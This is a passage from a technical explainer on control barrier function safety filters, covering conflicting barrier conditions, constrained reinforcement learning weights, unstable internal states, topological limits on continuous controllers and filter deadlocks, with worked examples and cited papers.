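u ≥ 1 − a and u ≤ b − 1.

An action can satisfy both conditions only if a + b ≥ 2. The filter therefore works for one second and then has no solution, even though a and b may both still be 1.

Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure how close a filter is to this point. Their joint-feasibility margin γ is the largest slack that a single permitted action can leave in all the barrier conditions at once. It is at least zero exactly when some permitted action satisfies every condition. In the example, γ = (a + b)/2 − 1. With u = 0, the margins develop as follows:

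| Time | a and b | Largest slack in either condition alone | Joint margin γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 s | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 s | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The calculation also gives each condition a weight, and the weights show which conditions conflict. Here both weights are ½, and the action cancels in the weighted sum of the two conditions.

Yang and He show the same effect with a simulated drone that must stay within 500 m of two fixed stations. The drone is 450 m from each station and flying away from them at 20.45 m/s. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² along each axis and updates its command every half second. At first γ is 12.0 m/s², so an ordinary filter lets the drone accelerate outwards for another half second. After that, γ is −0.19, although each condition alone would still have a slack of 0.15 to 0.34. The drone could stay near one station by also accelerating sideways towards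 it, but this would take it away from the other.

To prevent this, Yang and He try nine commands, ranging from the ordinary filter's command to the one with the largest current γ. They predict γ one step ahead for each command and choose the smallest change that keeps the predicted γ above a threshold. In the example, γ was 1.46 after the next step with this method.

Another simulation had four drones that had to stay in radio contact while one flew to a ship. In all 20 runs, each from a slightly different start, the ordinary filter ran out of permitted actions after about 32 seconds. The new controller first intervened after 30.5 or 31 seconds and completed all 20 runs. With the ship 10% closer, both controllers completed every run, and the new one never intervened.

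All 20 starts were small variations of one scenario, and a one-step prediction can't prove that a permitted action will still exist later. For a and b, looking ahead would give an earlier warning, but γ would still fall by 1 per second.

### When the minimum of several barriers is valid

Engineers often combine requirements by taking the minimum of several functions h₁, h₂ and so on. The minimum is nonnegative exactly where all of them are, so it describes the set where every requirement is met, but it does not guarantee that the system can stay there.

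If a system under a fixed policy never leaves either of two sets, it never leaves their intersection. But when the input is still free to be chosen, staying in one set may require a different action from staying in the other.

Freire and colleagues prove that the combined set is controlled invariant if two conditions hold:

- At every state in the set, one permitted action satisfies dhᵢ/dt ≥ −α(hᵢ) for all the functions at once, under every disturbance the design allows for.
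- Wherever one or more of the functions are zero, there is a direction in which all of those functions increase.

The example with a and b fails the first condition for every choice of α, because at a = b = 0 every action decreases at least one of them.

A different example shows why the second condition matters. Let h₁ = y − x² and h₂ = −y, and let the state move with dx/dt = 1 and dy/dt = 0. Both functions are nonnegative only at the origin, and their rates of change there are zero, so the first condition holds. But the state immediately leaves the origin. The second condition rules out this case because h₁ increases only upwards at the origin and h₂ only downwards, so no direction increases both.

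Shrinking the safe set often repairs an invalid barrier function, but it can't help with a and b, because their sum falls from every state. A second, independent input would solve the problem. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that some action always satisfies the conditions for upper and lower limits on several outputs together if the inputs are unlimited and affect the outputs in linearly independent ways. When several conditions restrict the same input direction in a linear system, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) derives explicit inequalities, similar to a + b ≥ 2. For some arrangements of actuators, engineers can then check a whole region with a linear program.

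### Costs that offset each other in a weighted sum

In reinforcement learning, designers often add several costs into one score. Suppose a policy may incur at most 0.06 of each of two costs per episode. Policy A incurs 0.05 of each, and policy B incurs 0.01 of the first and 0.08 of the second. B has the lower total, 0.09 compared with 0.10, but it exceeds the limit on the second cost, while A stays within both limits. Doubling the weight of the second cost reverses the ranking, so a better weight solves the problem in this case.

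*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weights produce the right policy. A robot monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, and can move between them only through a third place, R₀. From R₀ it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay for another step or return to R₀. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at R₀. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the task, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

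Now replace the requirements with a reward of 1 point per step at R₀, λ₁ points at R₁ and λ₂ points at R₂. The best policy depends on the weights:

- If λ₁ and λ₂ differ, the robot avoids the region with the lower weight.
- If they are equal and below 1, it returns to R₀ every second step. It then spends only half its time in the two regions, which together require two thirds.
- If they are equal and above 1, it stays in one region forever.
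- If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives the robot no reason to choose the right one.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by making the weights part of the state. The policy learns the best behaviour for many different weights, and the weights keep changing during operation:

λᵢ ← max{0, λᵢ + η(required share − actual share)}.

If the robot starts by alternating between R₀ and R₁, the weight of R₂ rises until the robot switches regions. The long-run shares then provably meet the requirements with probability one, provided that some policy could exceed every requirement and the measured shares are unbiased. The time at R₀ is close to the best possible, and the gap shrinks as the step size η decreases. The updates have to continue during operation, because the policy for any fixed pair of weights can fail in one of the ways listed above.

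A related approach adds the running total of each cost to the state. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), an earlier version by Sootla and colleagues (2022) imposes an infinite penalty once a total exceeds its limit. The 2026 method instead uses a bounded penalty based on how the total changes, which allows proofs of upper bounds on the reward lost and the violations incurred during learning.

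Long-run averages suit monitoring, since the robot can make up for a late visit, but they don't suit collision avoidance.

### A variable that the barrier ignores

A filter can enforce its own requirement and make another part of the system diverge. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show this by adding a third variable to the cart's equations of motion:

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = u,  dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + c·x₃.

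As with the cart, x₁ is a distance that must not become negative, and x₂ is its rate of change. The barrier function is h = x₁. The filter applies the barrier condition twice, with gains of 2 and 3, which gives

u ≥ −5x₂ − 6x₁.

If x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ are both nonnegative at the start, this keeps them nonnegative.

Without the filter, a linear-quadratic regulator brings all three variables to a resting point for both c = −1 and c = 1. With the filter, it still does so for c = −1, but for c = 1, x₃ grows without limit while x₁ remains nonnegative. The filter keeps x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ nonnegative, so their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is nonnegative too. A positive x₃ therefore grows at least as fast as e^t, and if it starts at 1, it exceeds 22,000 after ten seconds. The unfiltered controller also kept x₁ nonnegative in this simulation, so the filter caused the divergence without preventing a violation.

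A short calculation shows when a different filter could help. For c = 1, the difference between x₃ and x₁ obeys

d(x₃ − x₁)/dt = (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁.

If x₃ starts above x₁, x₃ − x₁ grows exponentially under every controller that keeps x₁ nonnegative, so x₃ can't stay bounded. If x₃ starts between 0 and x₁, a controller with enough acceleration could keep x₁ nonnegative and x₃ bounded, but this filter doesn't allow x₁ to fall fast enough.

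Choi and colleagues call their condition for avoiding such divergence the minimum phase condition. The internal state is the part of the state that h and its derivatives do not determine, which here is x₃. The slack in the barrier condition acts on the internal state as a nonnegative input. The minimum phase condition requires a rule for choosing this slack that makes the internal state converge to an equilibrium. For linear systems with one input, such a rule exists for every starting value only if the internal state is stable on its own, which here means c < 0.

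If the condition holds, the internal state converges strongly enough, and the barrier gains are high enough, then some controller that satisfies the barrier condition keeps the whole state bounded. Other controllers that the filter accepts may still let the state diverge. The theory assumes unlimited control input. In a simulation of a cart with a pole, the filter had to keep the pole within 60° of upright. When the controller left no slack in the barrier condition, the pole stayed within its limit but the cart kept drifting away. A controller that chose the slack to stabilise the cart still let it drift with a barrier gain of 2, but kept it bounded with a gain of 10.

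A second input can provide the missing control. Choi and colleagues removed the drag on the cart, so the condition no longer held with one input, and added a motor that turns the pole. A controller that used only this motor brought the pole to its target angle of 55° but exceeded the 60° limit on the way. The ordinary filter prevented this by pushing the cart, which then rolled away. They therefore added a second condition to the filter, requiring a Lyapunov function of the cart's position and velocity to decrease. With both conditions, the pole reached 55° without exceeding its limit, and the cart stopped drifting.

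### Safety and stability in one function

A filter with a Lyapunov condition and a barrier condition needs an action that satisfies both. Choi and colleagues prove that their minimum phase condition, with the same additional assumptions, guarantees a Lyapunov function for which such an action always exists. Romdlony and Jayawardhana (2016) proposed replacing both functions with a single control Lyapunov-barrier function. This function is positive at every unsafe state, and some action decreases it at every safe state except the target. A standard formula then turns this function into a continuous controller that is supposed to reach the target from every safe start without entering the unsafe region.

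Braun and Kellett prove in *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* that no smooth control Lyapunov barrier function exists if the unsafe region is bounded. A run that starts across an obstacle from the target must pass the obstacle on the left or the right to get there. Under a continuous controller, a small change in the starting point changes the path only slightly over any fixed time. So between the starting points that lead left and those that lead right, there must be one whose path goes neither way and never reaches the target.

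They illustrate this with a point in the plane that moves according to dx/dt = −x + u and whose target is the origin. With an obstacle around (2, 2), the combined function has a saddle point behind the obstacle. The gradient is zero there, so no action can make the function decrease, and runs that start farther out on the diagonal end at this point. With an obstacle around (2, 0), the function has a local minimum, which also traps runs that start nearby. Braun and Kellett (2020), in *Comment on “Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function”*, conclude that the original paper's examples do not meet its assumptions.

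The cart's wall doesn't cause this problem because the unsafe states p < 0 form an unbounded region that the cart never has to go around.

For bounded obstacles, Braun and Kellett propose a function with kinks, which lets the controller switch abruptly between passing on the left and on the right. They prove that a controller based on such a function can reach the target and avoid the obstacles, though it may be discontinuous. Near the switching line, a small sensor error could make the controller change sides repeatedly.

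Requiring a continuous controller can also be an obstacle when safety is the only goal. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) gives an example in which a point moves in the plane with dx/dt = x + u and must stay in the disc of radius 1 around the origin. The action u can point in any direction but always has length 1. The function h = 1 − |x|² is a valid control barrier function, because an action pointing towards the centre always satisfies the condition. But no continuous controller can satisfy it throughout the disc. At the edge, the action must point exactly towards the centre, so its direction makes one full turn as the state goes once around the edge. This is impossible if the direction varies continuously throughout the disc.

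De Sa and Ames derive a general test for closed and bounded safe sets whose Euler characteristic is not zero. This number describes the shape of a set, and is 1 for a disc and 0 for a ring. If a safe continuous controller exists, then for every continuous velocity field that never points inwards at the edge of the set, there is a state in the set where a permitted action produces exactly the field's velocity. In the disc example, the field x fails the test because matching it would require u = 0. A satellite that can turn about only two of its three axes fails a similar test, because no action turns it about the third axis alone.

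Most neural networks are continuous functions of their input, so further training cannot overcome these limits, though a policy with memory or an explicit switch might.

### Filters that stop the system

A filter can keep a system safe but also prevent it from reaching its target. Many filters enforce the barrier condition strictly but allow violations of the Lyapunov condition with a weighted penalty. Tan and Dimarogonas, in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, calculate where such a filter can bring the system to rest.

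In one example, a point with the dynamics dx/dt = −x + u must reach the origin while avoiding a disc of radius 2 centred at (0, 4). All simulated runs reach the origin except one, which stops at (0, 6), directly behind the disc. From there, moving straight towards the origin would take the point into the disc, and a small step sideways would not bring it closer. This deadlock exists for every p. Here it affects only runs that start directly behind the disc, but Tan and Dimarogonas cite Reis and colleagues (2020), in whose work such a resting point also attracts runs from around it.

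A run can also stop short of the target with no obstacle nearby. For the system dx/dt = x + u, the penalty for violating the Lyapunov condition may be smaller than the penalty for the effort needed to reach the target. The state then comes to rest up to √(2/p) from the origin, where p is the weight on the violation penalty. A higher weight reduces this error, which is at most 0.1 when p = 200.

Tan and Dimarogonas modify the filter so that it starts from a controller designed to reach the target and penalises only changes to that controller's action. This removes all unwanted resting points in the interior of the safe set, as well as those on the boundary where the action has no immediate effect on h. At (0, 6) the action does affect h, so the modification doesn't rule out that deadlock. Braun and Kellett's argument implies that no continuous controller could bring every run around the disc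 to the target.

### Two barriers where one is inactive

The action can have no immediate effect on h even at the boundary, where the filter matters most. Suppose the cart's filter uses

h = 1 − e² − 2v²,

where e = p − 1 is the position relative to the target. This is a valid control barrier function, since u = −e/2 keeps h constant. When the cart stands still at the wall, e = −1 and v = 0, so h is zero. Its rate of change is

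dh/dt = −2v(e + 2u),

which is zero for every u when v = 0. The filter therefore accepts even full acceleration into the wall. If the action changes only every 0.1 seconds, the cart is 2.5 cm past the wall's position at the next update.

*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2025) calls such a filter inactive and shows that a large class of designs cannot avoid the problem. If the input affects the system in the same way at every state, and one smooth function describes a closed and bounded safe set, the filter is inactive at one or more states on the boundary. Once the state leaves the set, the filter becomes active again and pushes it back. Repeated switching makes the action chatter.

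To fix this, they use two barrier functions whose inactive states don't coincide. For the cart, these are two ellipses, one shifted towards positive velocities and the other towards negative ones, and the safe set is their overlap. At the corner nearest the wall, one function sets a lower limit on the acceleration and the other an upper limit, so the filter can no longer accept every action.

Brunke and colleagues tested this on a real quadrotor, using barriers for its height and vertical speed. They compared a filter with one barrier to a filter with two, running both at 60 updates per second with the same unsafe controller proposing the actions. The quadrotor oscillated and left the safe set with one barrier but stayed inside with two.

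The flight test shows that the method can work, but it doesn't prove that the quadrotor will always stay safe. The theory guarantees safety only if the updates are fast enough. In a simulation with the cart's equations of motion, 10,000 updates per second was fast enough. At 100 per second, the extra safety allowance that the proof requires left the filter without a solution. Without this allowance, the two-barrier filter performed almost as well at 100 updates per second as at 10,000, but had no guarantee. With two barriers, designers must also check that some action always satisfies both conditions. Brunke and colleagues note that for general nonlinear systems, this often requires testing many sampled states.

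### What one value for the full state would cost

In principle, a better choice of number can account for both the conflict between a and b and the divergence of x₃. One such number is the safety value W, calculated for the full state under the best possible control, with the constraint margin ℓ defined as the smallest margin of all the requirements. W accounts for conflicts because the same control has to meet every requirement. From a = b = 2, W over the next T seconds is 2 − T, which is negative for any horizon longer than two seconds.

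W also covers x₃ if ℓ includes a limit on it, such as |x₃| ≤ 10. With this limit and c = 1, W is negative at every starting state where x₃ is above x₁, because either x₁ becomes negative or x₃ eventually exceeds its limit. But designers have to know that x₃ matters, because if they leave it out of ℓ, W can be positive at a state from which x₃ diverges.

The full state can also have too many variables for a grid. The four drones of Yang and He have 16 state variables, and a grid with the same resolution as the cart's, which has about 26,000 points, would need about 2 × 10³⁵ points. Engineers would have to use a learned approximation of W, which would need its own proof. Computing the joint-feasibility margin γ requires solving only a small optimisation problem at the current state, but γ doesn't show whether a permitted action will exist later.

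Even an exact W would not reveal the deadlock behind the disc, because a point that stays there forever never violates the safety requirement. Designers would have to add a deadline for reaching the target and include the remaining time in the state. The monitoring task would similarly need running totals of the time spent in each region. A negative W doesn't identify which requirements conflict. Engineers still need the separate margins, or weights like those of Yang and He, to decide whether to relax a limit or add an actuator.
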